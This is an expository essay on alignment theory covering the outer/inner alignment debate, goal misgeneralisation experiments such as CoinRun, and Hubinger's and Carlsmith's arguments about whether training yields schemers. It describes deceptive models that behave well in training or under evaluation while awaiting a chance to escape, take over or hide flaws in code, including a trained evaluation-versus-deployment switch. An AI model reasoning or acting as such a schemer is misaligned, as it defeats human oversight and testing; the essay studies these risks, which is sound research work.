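Hubinger published his definitions during an argument about this question. Days earlier, the alignment researcher John Wentworth had claimed in *"Inner Alignment Failures" Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures* (2020) that many supposed inner failures are really outer ones. He took outer alignment to mean that all systems that perform well in training also perform well in deployment. This is the every condition, with $M$ computed from the training data actually used.

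His proof is short. Let the best policy in training be

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi \, \mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at time $t$. Suppose training produces a policy that pursues some other goal and does harm once deployed. If that policy achieves the maximum, then the objective has a harmful optimum, which is an outer failure. If it doesn't, then training failed to find the best policy. So if the objective is outer aligned, only imperfect optimisation can produce a harmful model.

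Wentworth illustrated this with evolution. The contraceptive pill did not exist in the environment where humans evolved, so wanting it did not reduce fitness there. He called birth control an outer failure because evolution had optimised for fitness in the wrong environment. Masturbation was available all along, and he supposed that it reduced fitness slightly and that a better search would have avoided this loss, so he called it an inner failure. His clearest case of an inner failure was genes that bias inheritance in their own favour even when this makes the organism less fit, because those genes exploit a flaw in the search.

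By the same reasoning, the agent that goes to red things is an outer alignment failure, since it earns the maximum reward in every training maze. A deceptive model that behaves as intended until deployment is also one, if its training performance is optimal.

A commenter replied that this makes almost every problem an outer alignment problem. Training can never reproduce everything that happens in deployment, so any failure that first appears in deployment will count as a failure of the objective. Wentworth answered that the two environments don't have to be identical, because a suitable architecture can generalise across the difference. This only works if the architecture rules out the bad optimal policies. If it merely makes them unlikely, they are still in $M$ and the every condition fails.

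Hubinger replied that his definition concerned only the objective function, not the training process. He meant the expectation to cover all data, including deployment data. A deceptive model has to misbehave on some data point, and it is not optimal there, so it is not in $M$. Deception is therefore always an inner alignment failure.

Wentworth and Hubinger both wanted every optimal model to be aligned, but they disagreed about which data should determine what is optimal. Wentworth objected that a model can misbehave on inputs that are rare in training but common in deployment, with almost no effect on its average training loss. Hubinger answered that in supervised learning, where each input comes with a correct answer, a model with perfect loss must give the right answer on every input, however rare. For reinforcement learning, he would judge the policy in the deployment environment.

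But the same input doesn't always have the same correct answer. The discussion gave the example of predicting cancer from an MRI scan, which doesn't contain enough information to settle the diagnosis. Even with unlimited data, identical scans would come from patients with and without cancer, so the best a model could do is learn how often each occurs. Suppose patients with a certain image have cancer 30% of the time in the training hospitals and 60% of the time where doctors later use the model. The best answer for one group is wrong for the other, however many times the model has seen the image. Hubinger's result holds only if we specify that the loss uses the deployment frequencies, which assumes away much of what makes deployment hard.

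Wentworth later updated his post, saying he thought the others were using "inner alignment" for generalisation errors whether or not the model contained an optimizer. Restating his argument in their terms, he said that a system is aligned if it has outer alignment, full optimisation and no generalisation error, and that mesa-optimizers are a separate problem only where they exploit imperfect optimisation. Hubinger agreed that his definition of outer alignment excluded generalisation errors, and that these errors can occur without a mesa-optimizer.

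Neither definition gives inductive bias any role in whether a loss is outer aligned. Wentworth's condition, taken literally, rules out a loss with even one harmful optimum, however helpful the bias. Under Hubinger's, a loss whose optimum on all data is good counts as outer aligned even if the bias is harmful. The commenter who worked through the maze example preferred something like requiring only that some optimum be aligned, because objectives whose every optimum is aligned seemed practically impossible to find. Whether training reached an aligned model would then depend on the data and the bias.

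### Models that differ only in motive

Hubinger's claim about deception relies on the deceptive model misbehaving at some point. But two models could give the same output on every input, one because it wants to be helpful and the other because it is waiting for an opportunity that no input provides. A loss computed from outputs is the same for both, so either both are in $M$ or neither is. If alignment is about behaviour, both models are aligned, but if it is about motive, the "every" condition fails for any such loss that the helpful model minimises, even with infinite data.

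A model's motives could matter even if it returns the right output for every input. Designers care about motives largely because they help predict what a model will do in untried cases, and here none remain. But a commenter on Wentworth's post pointed out that the model's computation could still hack the machine it runs on. Hubinger answered that such effects should count as part of the output. With this change the definition holds, but it describes a loss that nobody computes, since real losses score the text or the move in the game and not what happened to the computer.

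Testers see only some of the inputs, so two models can behave the same in testing and differently later. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves that no test based on behaviour can distinguish models that agree on everything tested and differ elsewhere. The proof is almost immediate, because the theorem assumes that such a pair exists. The theorem doesn't cover models that agree on all inputs, but no amount of testing could distinguish those either.

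In his illustration, agents cross a bridge over lava on a small grid. The bridge always has guardrails in evaluation, but only half the time in deployment. One agent always avoids the lava, and another takes a shortcut whenever it sees few guardrails. Over 100,000 evaluation episodes each, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In deployment, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.4%.

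Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to output one label when its instructions announced an evaluation and a different label when they announced deployment. With the exact wording used in training, it gave the intended label every time on new prompts. He argues that this is evidence against relying on inductive bias to rule out such models, because ordinary training on about 1,500 examples produced one. The evidence is weak, because the training data explicitly rewarded the switch, so models with and without it did not have equal loss and the choice between them was not left to inductive bias. The switch also depended heavily on the wording. When he reworded the instructions, the model gave the intended label in only 459 of 2,880 cases, and in only one of the 1,440 cases meant to indicate deployment.

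He suggests looking at the network's internal activity as well as its outputs. *Outer vs inner misalignment* makes the related point that if designers learn to give rewards that depend on a network's internal activations, more failures will count as outer failures, meaning failures to reward the right thing. According to the essay, this is an advantage because outer failures are easier to identify and fix.

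A written objective can distinguish between models with identical behaviour. In the model with output $abx$, the parameters $(a, b) = (1, 4)$ and $(2, 2)$ give the same output on every input. But a penalty on $a^2 + b^2$ is 17 for the first and 8 for the second, so adding the penalty to the loss selects the second over the first. The penalty measures the size of the parameters, which has no known connection to motive. To select for good motives in the same way, training would need a computable measure of motive, and Santos-Grueiro does not claim that current methods for reading a network's internals are good enough to provide one.

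## When a model learns the wrong goal, was the objective misspecified?

In 2019, the agent that goes to red things instead of doors was only a thought experiment. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes a real agent trained with the same kind of fault. The researchers rewarded exactly what they wanted, but people still disagree about whether the objective was misspecified.

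### The coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, a simple video game, a character starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earned a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. A program generated widely varied levels, so the agent couldn't succeed by memorising a sequence of moves. For the test, the researchers put the coin in a random place that the agent could reach.

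The agent still competently reached the right-hand end, and it generally ignored the coin. It sometimes picked the coin up by accident, so its success rate means little without a comparison. *CoinRun* (2023), a later replication, found that the agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent had learned to avoid monsters and lava. In another replication, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, made the coin invisible. The agent got almost the same average reward, which is hard to explain if it was looking for the coin.

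This behaviour fits the goal of reaching the wall as well as the goal of going right. To tell the two apart, Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the wall. It reached the wall 114 times and kept moving right every time.

The agent had an *actor*, which chooses the moves, and a *critic*, which estimates how much reward is still to come and so guides the actor's training. The critic gave its highest estimates when the character was just to the left of the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. The actor and the critic had therefore learned different wrong goals from the same reward function, which the researchers attributed to their different inductive biases.

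They also trained agents on mixtures in which some levels had the coin in a random place. With just 2% of such levels, the agents were much more likely to go for the coin, and larger shares helped further. Shah and colleagues instead let the coin appear anywhere in the last fifth of the level during training, and the agent went on to find coins anywhere in the level, including places where it had never seen one. Once "go right" stopped earning full reward, the same kind of training led to the goal the designers wanted, so the inductive bias didn't simply favor the wrong goal.

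### Correct feedback and an unintended goal

Shah and colleagues call it *goal misgeneralisation* when a model behaves as though it were pursuing an unintended goal despite receiving correct feedback during training. Langosco and colleagues adopted this term in place of their own, "objective robustness failure".

The fuller definition has three conditions. In the new situation, the model must still have the capabilities it needs for the intended goal, its behaviour must not fit that goal, and its behaviour must fit some other goal. A model counts as capable of a task if a little extra training or a better prompt would get it to do the task well. A model can meet all three conditions without containing any representation of a goal.

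In one example, an agent has to visit coloured spheres in a certain order. In training it often had a partner who knew the order, and it learned to follow the partner. When the researchers turned its view upside down, the agent got stuck, which is a failure but not goal misgeneralisation. It did show goal misgeneralisation when they gave it a partner who visited the spheres in the wrong order. It followed the partner skilfully and collected one penalty after another, even though it could observe its past rewards.

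Goal misgeneralisation requires correct feedback, which separates it from *specification gaming*, where the reward itself is wrong and a model scores highly by doing something the designers don't want. Shah and colleagues write that the feedback in goal misgeneralisation is underspecified, meaning that it fits more than one goal. They call the training objective the "design objective", describe it as the one "actually used to build the AI system", and identify it with the function that scores the model. Under this definition, specification gaming is an outer failure and goal misgeneralisation is an inner one.

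*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) also classifies CoinRun this way, because the agent received a reward if and only if it collected the coin. But it also describes goal misspecification as "often due to under-specification", so even people who agree about CoinRun can mean different things by an underspecified goal.

The definition can be hard to apply, because it depends on what feedback the model would have received for the behaviour. InstructGPT, an early language model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suspected that it had seen few harmful requests in training and had learned to be informative whatever the request. But its raters were told to put helpfulness before harmlessness, so they might have preferred the harmful answer. If so, the feedback was wrong and the behaviour wasn't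 goal misgeneralisation. One of the people who built InstructGPT guessed that the ratings for such answers were noisy, and Shah and colleagues left the case open.

### Did the designers specify the wrong goal anyway?

One argument holds that CoinRun was a specification failure after all. The reward, the training levels and the inductive bias together determined what the agent learned. Chance probably played only a small part, because Langosco and colleagues got the same behaviour from several random starting points. The designers chose the reward, the levels, the architecture and the update rule. Different levels produced an agent that went for the coin, and a different architecture might have too. On this argument, the designers' specification included all of these choices, and together they produced an agent that goes right.

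Earlier papers already contain the pieces of this argument. *Risks from Learned Optimization* begins by observing that in machine learning we specify both an objective function and a learning algorithm. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. They come closer to the argument when they remark that more varied environments or "a different inductive bias may be necessary to specify" the intended behaviour. If designers can specify behaviour by choosing a bias, presumably they can also misspecify it that way. The choice also affects what a network learns. When Teney and colleagues changed a network's activation function, they shifted which half of a collage it relied on.

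Still, choosing something is not the same as stating what one wants. Engineers who set a reward of 10 for reaching the coin are stating that reaching the coin is good, and that statement can misrepresent what they want. They usually pick an architecture because it trains well, so the choice can suit the task badly but can't misstate their goal. This reply seems right for architectures and update rules. It is weaker for a penalty added to the loss to get simpler models, since the programmer who adds it is stating a preference, though not one about coins.

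One might also say that nobody specified the bias because nobody understood it. No one could have told from the network and the update rule that the actor would learn to go right while the critic learned to value the wall. Shah and colleagues concede that the goal misgeneralisation view of training "does not predict in advance" which goal a model will learn.

But designers who write a bad reward usually don't foresee its consequences either, so ignorance of the consequences can't be what distinguishes a bias from a reward. The difference is that designers can check the reward. They can place the character at the far wall, put the coin somewhere else, run the reward code and see that it returns 0. To learn what an inductive bias favours in that situation, they generally have to train an agent and watch it. Shah and colleagues hope that a better understanding of inductive biases will let designers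 adjust them to favour the intended goal, which would make choosing a bias much more like writing a reward.

The most damaging reply to the argument is that if everything the designers chose counts as specified, then every failure is a misspecification. The term would then cover the agent that runs past the coin, an agent whose programmer rewarded the wrong thing, and the agent that gets stuck when its view is upside down. An engineer told that the objective was misspecified would learn nothing about what to change.

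A defender of the argument can answer by saying whether the reward, the data or the inductive bias was wrong. This answer still holds designers responsible for all three, which is hard to dispute. It also separates kinds of failure again, though the word "misspecified" no longer marks the difference. The remaining disagreement is mostly about words, and the practical question is which part caused a given failure.

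### Sorting failures by cause

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, tried several answers in *Outer vs inner misalignment*. The first considers a trained agent that does something competent but undesirable in a new environment. The failure is outer if the original reward function would give this behaviour a high reward, and inner if it would give it a low one. The CoinRun agent's failure is then inner, because running past the coin earns nothing.

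Ngo worries about using this test when the new environment is very different, because there may be many reasonable ways to extend the reward function to it. This can happen even in a small game. In the maze experiment, the agent was rewarded for reaching a yellow line, but the test had no yellow lines. Langosco and colleagues therefore call the result goal misgeneralisation only if the agent was meant to collect lines rather than gems.

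Another objection, which applies even when the reward function is perfectly clear, is that a reward an agent never received in training can't have shaped the agent, so it seems a strange basis for explaining what went wrong. Suppose two teams train agents on CoinRun levels in which the coin is always at the right end. Team A's code gives 10 for reaching the coin, while Team B's code mistakenly gives 10 for reaching the right end. As long as the agent can't do one without the other in training, both programs return the same number at every step. If both teams start with the same random numbers, they end up with agents that have identical parameters.

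Now the coin moves, and the agent runs past it to the wall. By Team A's code it earns 0, so the failure is inner. By Team B's code it earns 10, so the failure is outer. The classification depends entirely on a line of code that had no effect on the agent. (Many researchers have trouble with such cases, as Rohin Shah found when he put a quiz, *Pop quiz*, to a group of them.)

The difference between the teams affects how they would fix the agent, but it can't explain how the agent learned to move right. Team A can move the coin around and keep training with its existing code, whereas Team B would have to fix its reward first.

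Ngo avoids this problem by dividing failures by cause. Outer failures come from wrong training rewards, and inner failures come from inductive biases, so the division depends only on the rewards the agent actually received and how it generalised from them. He expected outer failures to be more common when the new situation resembles training, and inner failures to be more common when the situation is very different.

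Under this division, both teams get the same verdict, as they should, since they have the same agent. The verdict is presumably "inner", because no reward given in training was incorrect. A drawback is that Team B's programmer made an ordinary mistake in the reward, and the division doesn't count it as a cause of anything. That is correct for this agent, but a reviewer looking for bad reward code would need a different test.

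Ngo's refinement is to ask how much the training rewards would have had to change, but this question has no clear answer for the two-weight model or for CoinRun. If the CoinRun levels stay as they are, the designers have no wrong reward to correct. If they can add levels, moving the coin in 2% of them greatly reduces the failure. The missing levels are neither a wrong reward nor an inductive bias, so they don't clearly fit a division with only two causes.

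If making 2% of levels unusual is enough to change what an agent learns, its bias towards the wrong goal can't have been very strong.

### Predicting which goal a model learns

Langosco and colleagues expected agents to learn goals that correlate with the reward in training but are easier to learn, either because they depend on simpler features or because the agent achieves them more often. This fits well with what happened in one of their games, where the agent had to collect keys to open chests and earned a reward only for opening a chest. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest.

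It is much easier to explain a failure this way afterwards than to predict it. Predicting the maze result, for instance, would have required knowing whether colour or shape was easier for that network to learn. Shah and colleagues point out that they designed many of their examples to go wrong, so the examples are weak evidence of how often goal misgeneralisation occurs in practice. Language models have produced further surprises, notably emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly much more broadly.

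In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues call a level *distinguishing* if pursuing the wrong goal there can reduce the agent's reward. They studied how rare such levels can be before ordinary training can produce an agent with the wrong goal. Let $\alpha$ be the share of distinguishing levels in training, and scale the rewards so that an agent earns between 0 and 1 per level. An agent that always pursues the wrong goal does as well as possible on all the other levels, so its average reward is at most $\alpha$ below the best agent's. Real training stops within some $\varepsilon$ of the best average, so if $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, it can stop at the agent with the wrong goal.

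They then trained agents in three small maze games, with values of $\alpha$ from 0.00001 to 0.1. In one game, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the top left corner. The mouse kept going to the corner until the cheese was elsewhere in about 10% of the training levels. A version of the game with keys and chests also needed about 10%. In the third game, where the cheese usually lies on a dish, about 1% was enough. Including the 2% in CoinRun, the percentages needed in these four simple games differ by up to a factor of about ten. The theorem doesn't explain this difference, because it only establishes when goal misgeneralisation is possible. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state that they did not try to model inductive bias.

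An agent's *regret* in a level is the difference between the reward it gets and the reward the best possible agent would get. A second program, the adversary, can look for levels where the agent's regret is high, replacing the random choice of training levels. A mouse that goes to the corner instead of the cheese has high regret whenever the cheese is away from the corner, so the adversary supplies more of these levels until the mouse learns to go to the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that if training comes within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible worst-case regret, the agent will be within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward on any mixture of the available levels.

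In the game with the corner, all the adversarial methods worked when 1% of the levels were distinguishing. The strongest method worked in all three games at every nonzero share the researchers tried, down to one level in 100,000. However, it used an exact calculation of the best possible reward in each level, which designers of more complicated systems won't have. When it had to estimate that reward, it did worse than ordinary training in the game with keys and chests.

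The method also assumes that the reward function is right in the rare levels. Team A could use it, because its code returns 0 when the agent runs past the coin, so regret there is high. Under Team B's code, regret in those levels is zero, so the adversary would never find the problem.

When designers can't train a model on the new situations, they might still try to predict what it will do there from what it did in training. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculated how precise such predictions can be. In their main example, an AI chooses between two treatments and has learned correctly how each one affects its patients. The doctors want to use it for patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level, and they need to predict how much better the AI expects treatment 1 to be than treatment 0 for these patients,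 on a scale from −1 to 1. Even if the AI pursues exactly the health measure the designers chose, the training data only show that the answer lies between −0.4 and 0.8, so the AI might prefer either treatment.

Next, they supposed that the AI had instead learned a goal that tends to agree with the designers' measure, which they call *approximate inner alignment*. If patients who are healthy by the designers' measure are also healthy by the AI's standard at least 90% of the time, the range widens to between −0.64 and 0.82. If the designers don't know how the two are related, the range is −1 to 1, and they can't learn anything about the AI's choice from the training data.

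The 90% in this example is an assumption. The designers can observe their own measure but not the AI's, so they would have to estimate the figure from knowledge of which goals training tends to produce. Even a perfect match in training may not be enough to predict what the AI will do elsewhere. In CoinRun, reaching the end also meant reaching the coin in every training level, which left open what the agent would do when the coin moved.

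## How does the simplicity argument for scheming work?

Moving the coin during training taught the CoinRun agent to go for it, but varied training may not remove every wrong goal. A model that understands it is in training might do exactly what its designers want until training ends, in order to gain power later. Such a model, called a *schemer*, would go for the coin wherever the designers put it during training.

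Hubinger (2022) argued in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* that ordinary training will produce schemers by default, partly because a schemer can be simpler than a model with the right goal. He assumed that training is so varied that a model must fully understand what the designers want to do well. Several kinds of model can meet this requirement and behave identically in training, so the outcome depends on inductive bias. He defined training as the whole period before the model could do something catastrophic that its designers can't correct in time. A schemer has little reason to give itself away before then.

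### Three reasons to behave well

Hubinger borrowed an analogy from the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris. Suppose God wants people who follow the Bible. Jesus Christ follows it because he already wants exactly what God wants. Martin Luther follows it because he wants to do whatever the Bible tells him, and he studies it closely to find out. Blaise Pascal would rather do mathematics, but he follows the Bible strictly because he is afraid of hell. Hubinger calls the corresponding models internally, corrigibly and deceptively aligned, respectively.

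Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, a long report on whether training will produce schemers, uses different terms. A *training saint* values the very thing that training rewards, such as getting coins. A *reward-on-the-episode seeker* values the reward itself, within the stretch of time over which training pushes the model to do well. The terms match up roughly as follows:

| Hubinger's term | Analogy | Why the model does well in training | Carlsmith's nearest term |
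|---|---|---|---|
| Internally aligned | Christ | It wants what training rewards | Training saint |
| Corrigibly aligned | Luther | It wants to do whatever some source asks of it | Training saint or reward-on-the-episode seeker |
| Deceptively aligned | Pascal | It wants something else later | Schemer |

Carlsmith's types also include models like the original CoinRun agent, which pursue some other goal that happens to earn full reward throughout training. Hubinger assumes that training is varied, which rules out most of these models.

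The middle row is uncertain because Carlsmith could not see a clear difference between internal and corrigible alignment. Hubinger describes a corrigibly aligned model as having a pointer to something in its world model, its internal picture of how things are. But a model that values coins presumably values them through its concept of a coin, which is also part of its world model. Hubinger replied, in a comment Carlsmith prints, that he thinks goals are essentially always pointers of this kind, and that he mostly included the internally aligned type for teaching purposes. He cares about comparing a schemer with a model that values human approval. Carlsmith prefers to say that training specifies the things people approve of, such as honesty, in which case a model that values approval itself is a reward seeker.

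### Adding up the complexity

Hubinger's simplicity argument assumes low *path dependence*, meaning that similar training runs end in much the same model. (He has a separate argument for high path dependence.) One can then compare the finished models directly and ask which is simplest. He defines a model's complexity as roughly the length of the code needed to specify the algorithm that its weights carry out.

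He pictures a model as having three parts: a world model, an optimisation procedure that finds ways to achieve things, and a goal. If $K$ is the number of bits needed to write something down, then

$$K(\text{model}) = K(\text{world model}) + K(\text{optimisation procedure}) + K(\text{goal})$$

All three types of model need to understand the world equally well, and all of them need to be equally good at finding ways to achieve things. So the first two terms are the same for each type, and the difference between an aligned model and a schemer is only the difference between their goals:

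$$K(\text{aligned}) - K(\text{schemer}) = K(\text{aligned goal}) - K(\text{schemer's goal})$$

The internally aligned model must have everything the designers want written into its goal, which takes many bits if they want something complicated.

The corrigibly aligned model needs only a description that always leads to what the designers want. Hubinger compares it to a duckling that treats the first thing it sees as its mother. This rule is short, but it fails if the duckling sees a person first. A model might similarly learn to do whatever is written on a certain computer, or whatever the head of the company says, but each of these rules fails in some situation. Hubinger thinks that if the designers' objective is complicated, a rule good enough for all the situations in training is complicated too.

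The schemer can have any long-term goal, because every such goal gives it the same reason to behave well for now. It might want gold coins or paperclips, and training can settle on whichever goal is simplest. The complexity of that goal doesn't depend on what the designers want, so if their objective is complicated enough, the schemer is the simplest of the three.

A member of the audience objected that a schemer needs its own goal plus a model of the training process, so it should be more complex. Hubinger answered that the schemer needs more computation but not a longer description. Its weights contain the goal, the world model and a general ability to plan, which the other models have too. The schemer works out "I should do what training rewards" each time it runs, so its weights don't need to store that conclusion.

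Suppose, using invented numbers, that the simplest adequate aligned goal takes 30 bits and the simplest long-term goal takes 20. If each extra bit halves the probability that training selects a model, the schemer with that long-term goal is about 1,000 times more likely than the aligned model. Hubinger described designers facing such a gap as some number of bits "underwater". He thought they could perhaps make up ten bits with a modest measure such as combining several models, but that 10,000 bits might force them to redesign training from the bottom up. He did not know how large the gap really is.

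The argument is weaker when the objective is simple. Language models are first trained to predict the next piece of text. In later work that Carlsmith cites, Hubinger and others called the complexity of this goal "competitive with the simplest possible long-term goals", so they were less worried about scheming at that stage. Carlsmith is puzzled by this, since he doesn't see why prediction error should be much simpler than reward. In comments under the talk, Hubinger estimated a chance of about 70% of eventually getting a schemer if people keep scaling up language modelling without limit, and about 90% if they do the same with reinforcement learning in complex environments. He asked readers not to take the figures too seriously.

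He also expected real models to be a messy mix of types rather than fit the three-part picture exactly, and he thought the same analysis would apply to how much of each type a model contains.

### Why a speed bias would help

Training might also have a *speed bias*, a preference for models that need less computation to produce an answer. This would make schemers less likely. A model that values coins can start looking for coins right away, while a schemer first has to reason that doing well now will get it more of what it wants later.

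Hubinger saw only a little hope in this because he thought a strong speed bias would make models worse at their jobs. In his view, larger models do better because extra computation lets them use simpler algorithms. He also pointed to *double descent*, in which a network's error on new data can fall, rise to a peak and then fall again as the network gets larger. In an experiment on translation, the peak came at about the size where the network could just fit its training data, so picking the smallest network that fits the data would give the one that does worst on new data. He concluded that simplicity helps more than speed on real-world data, and he expected developers to move further away from speed as they look for models that generalise well.

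The evidence from double descent is less clear than this suggests. Carlsmith reports Rohin Shah's observation that current models don't fit their training data in the first place. Also, the smallest network in the experiment does the least computation but has the fewest parameters, and parameter count is one measure of complexity. If the graph counts against speed, it arguably counts against that kind of simplicity too.

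Designers could instead penalise the average amount of reasoning, for example by favouring short written chains of thought. Hubinger expected this to discourage scheming on easy inputs, where it would be wasted effort, but not on hard ones that require a lot of reasoning anyway.

### Simple in what sense?

Carlsmith complains that people who make simplicity arguments are often vague about what they mean by "simple", and he separates three meanings.

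One measure of simplicity is the length of the program needed to write the network's algorithm in a language such as Python. This is closest to Hubinger's definition. The length depends on the language. Theorists often ignore this because a change of language adds at most a constant, but Carlsmith isn't sure the constant is small enough to ignore here. It could matter if two goals differ by only a few dozen bits.

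Another notion of simplicity is the number of parameters that the network uses for the algorithm. Training would favour simplicity in this sense because parameters that don't have to store a complicated goal can do something else that improves the reward. Carlsmith finds this the most convincing reason to think that simplicity matters. But if simplicity improves the loss, the schemer and the saint would no longer have exactly the same loss.

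People also call a hypothesis simple when they only mean that it was likely to begin with. If a thousand people in a town are equally likely to be the murderer, "the murderer is a man" is simpler in this sense than "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog". But simplicity in this sense can't explain why training favours schemers, because calling them simple already means that training favours them.

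This last meaning makes it easy to confuse the simplicity argument with arguments from the number of possible schemers. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* rejects those arguments for treating the possibilities as equally likely without good reason. Hubinger's argument requires a wide choice of goals only so that a very simple one will be among them.

Mingard and colleagues measured a bias towards simple functions, but it doesn't carry over easily to goals. A saint and a schemer compute the same outputs throughout training, and nobody has shown which of them computes the simpler function overall. Carlsmith adds that a bias towards simplicity may help networks because patterns in the world tend to be simple. Unless there are moral facts of the right kind, there is no true goal for a model to discover, so this explanation gives no reason to expect simple goals.

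### How much could a simpler goal save?

Carlsmith then grants that training favours simplicity and estimates how much a schemer would gain from it. Take a language model with a trillion parameters. Suppose that it uses at most 1% of them to represent concepts as complex as honesty, and that it knows at least 10,000 such concepts. Then the cost per concept is at most

$$\frac{0.01 \times 10^{12}}{10^4} = 10^6$$

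parameters. Even if the schemer's goal took only one parameter, the saving would be about a millionth of the model. (Strictly, the million is an average, so honesty could cost more if it is an unusually difficult concept. Carlsmith considers his assumptions conservative.)

However, the schemer doesn't really save this million, because it has to know what honesty is to pass for honest. Hubinger himself assumes that every type of model fully understands what the designers want. The comparison therefore depends on how many extra parameters a model needs to use a concept as a goal when the concept is already in its world model. Carlsmith compares pleasure with wabi-sabi, the Japanese appreciation of imperfect and impermanent beauty. Wabi-sabi may be harder to learn, but it isn't obvious that someone who has learned both concepts needs more parameters to pursue wabi-sabi than to pursue pleasure.

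Pointing to a concept may still take some parameters. Imagine the concepts in a numbered list, with pleasure at number 15 and wabi-sabi at number 125,355. The first number takes 4 bits to write and the second takes 17, so if simpler concepts come earlier in the list, simpler goals also take fewer bits to point to. But Carlsmith supposes that the model has $2^{50}$ concepts, about a thousand trillion, and a 50-bit number is enough to identify any of them. If each bit takes one parameter, and the simplest goal of a well-behaved non-schemer has a pointer of about average length, a schemer saves at most about 50 parameters, or one 20-billionth of the model's total. For a list as long as an unabridged dictionary, with about 500,000 entries, 19 bits would be enough.

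Whether 50 bits is a small number depends on why simplicity matters. If it matters because spare parameters can be used for other things, 50 parameters in a trillion make no difference. But if the probability of a model halves with each bit, 50 bits make a schemer about $10^{15}$ times more likely. Carlsmith acknowledges that the case is easier to make if training favors simplicity for its own sake, but he questions why we should expect it to do so that strongly. Mingard and colleagues found something like the halving rule, but for functions computed by small random networks. The rule could also count against schemers, who would lose the whole advantage if their reasoning needed even 60 extra bits in the weights.

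A commenter on Hubinger's talk had made a similar point about pointers. To do well in training, a schemer must aim at whatever training rewards, so it must have some way to pick out that target. An aligned model could use the same pointer to specify its goal.

Hubinger gives part of his answer in the talk. The schemer doesn't need a fixed pointer, because its long-term goal gives it a reason to act on anything it learns about what training rewards. A scheming duckling would switch to the right mother as soon as it learned which one its trainers had in mind. The corrigibly aligned duckling would keep following the first thing it saw until training corrected that rule.

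Someone in the audience then asked whether a model could point to the reward signal. Hubinger said it might, but "the reward signal" could mean the mathematical function, the values stored in the computer or several other things. He also thought a model could pick out people more easily than reward. He added that designers could change the stored values but not their instructions, then check whether the model followed the values or the instructions. This last reply assumes very thorough testing, and a model that seeks reward might behave well in such a test if it expects the designers to correct the values afterwards.

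The size of the schemer's advantage therefore depends on how hard it is to write a pointer that picks out the right target in every training situation. Carlsmith gets 50 bits by assuming that the target is already a single entry in the list. If the model can only describe what the designers want by combining many concepts, the pointer gets longer, though it would still be tiny compared with a trillion parameters.

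### What scheming costs

Carlsmith weighs these simplicity benefits against the extra reasoning a schemer has to do. It must work out that performing well in training serves its long-term goal. It must also check whether the time has come to escape or take over, and designers can make this harder by setting traps that look like opportunities. Some schemers might do more, such as hiding flaws in the code they write, and would also have to avoid leaving evidence.

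Carlsmith's estimate covers only the decision to perform well. Suppose that a network computes its answer in at most 10,000 sequential steps and that the decision takes at least ten of them. If the model finishes deciding before it starts the task, about 0.1% of its computation goes to scheming. Even on the generous assumption that the simpler goal saves a million parameters, the saving is at most 0.0001% of the total. The share of computation used is a thousand times larger than the share of parameters saved, so he thinks that speed probably outweighs simplicity. If he is right, designers need only a weak bias toward speed.

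A percentage of computation and a percentage of parameters aren't directly comparable, though, and Carlsmith calls the estimate initial and hazy. It also depends heavily on the assumption about waiting. Networks compute in parallel, so one part might compute the decision to behave well while the rest works on the task, which would make the extra computation much smaller than 0.1%. But many networks have far fewer than 10,000 steps. If a network has 120 layers, as GPT-4 reportedly does, and each layer counts as ten steps, then ten steps are almost 1% of the total.

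Hubinger also suggested that a model with a memory could decide once and store the result. Carlsmith replied that a stored conclusion starts to look like something written into the parameters, so it would make the schemer more complex instead. Today's models often write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and one decision at the start of a long chain adds proportionally little computation. A commenter looking back at the talk thought this part of the analysis needed redoing for that reason.

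Both effects may also be too small to matter. Developers don't train until every fraction of a percent of computation is in use, and Carlsmith thinks other factors, such as when training stops, could easily outweigh differences of this size. He puts the chance of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed, somewhat better than human-level model that is produced by standard training and understands its situation. He gives the simplicity argument little independent weight in that estimate.

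### Maximising hydrogen

If training picks the simplest long-term goal regardless of the path it takes, the goal need not have anything to do with training. Suppose "maximise hydrogen" is the simplest long-term goal for a model that understands the world. Then an agent trained only to collect coins should end up wanting to maximise hydrogen. Carlsmith finds this hard to believe, and most stories about schemers feature goals with some link to training, such as wanting gold things forever. He notes that human goals also have an obvious connection to reproduction, although evolution may depend heavily on the path it takes.

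A defender could say that concepts that come up often in training are easier for the model to use as goals. This would explain why the agent ends up with gold as its goal and not hydrogen. But coins and reward come up more than almost anything else in training, so the same effect would also make the goals of saints and reward seekers simpler.

The argument faces a further problem if training continues to simplify goals after a model has begun to scheme. A model that wants gold things forever has little reason to protect that goal through good behaviour if training will replace it with a simpler goal about hydrogen anyway. Hubinger replied that the model should reason about what kind of model it is rather than about what its behaviour will cause. For all it knows, its goal is the one training favours most, in which case training will keep the model only if it also has a low loss. So it should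 behave well just in case. Carlsmith answered that a model wouldn't have this doubt if it could see that its goal isn't the simplest.

All these calculations assume that the goal is a separate part of the network, which training could change from coins to hydrogen without changing anything else. A real network might instead be a mix of habits, impulses and rules of thumb, with no clear line between its goals and its methods for pursuing them. In that case, the complexity of the goal isn't a separate term in the sum. A schemer's extra reasoning might also need its own machinery, so the terms that cancelled in Hubinger's comparison might no longer cancel.

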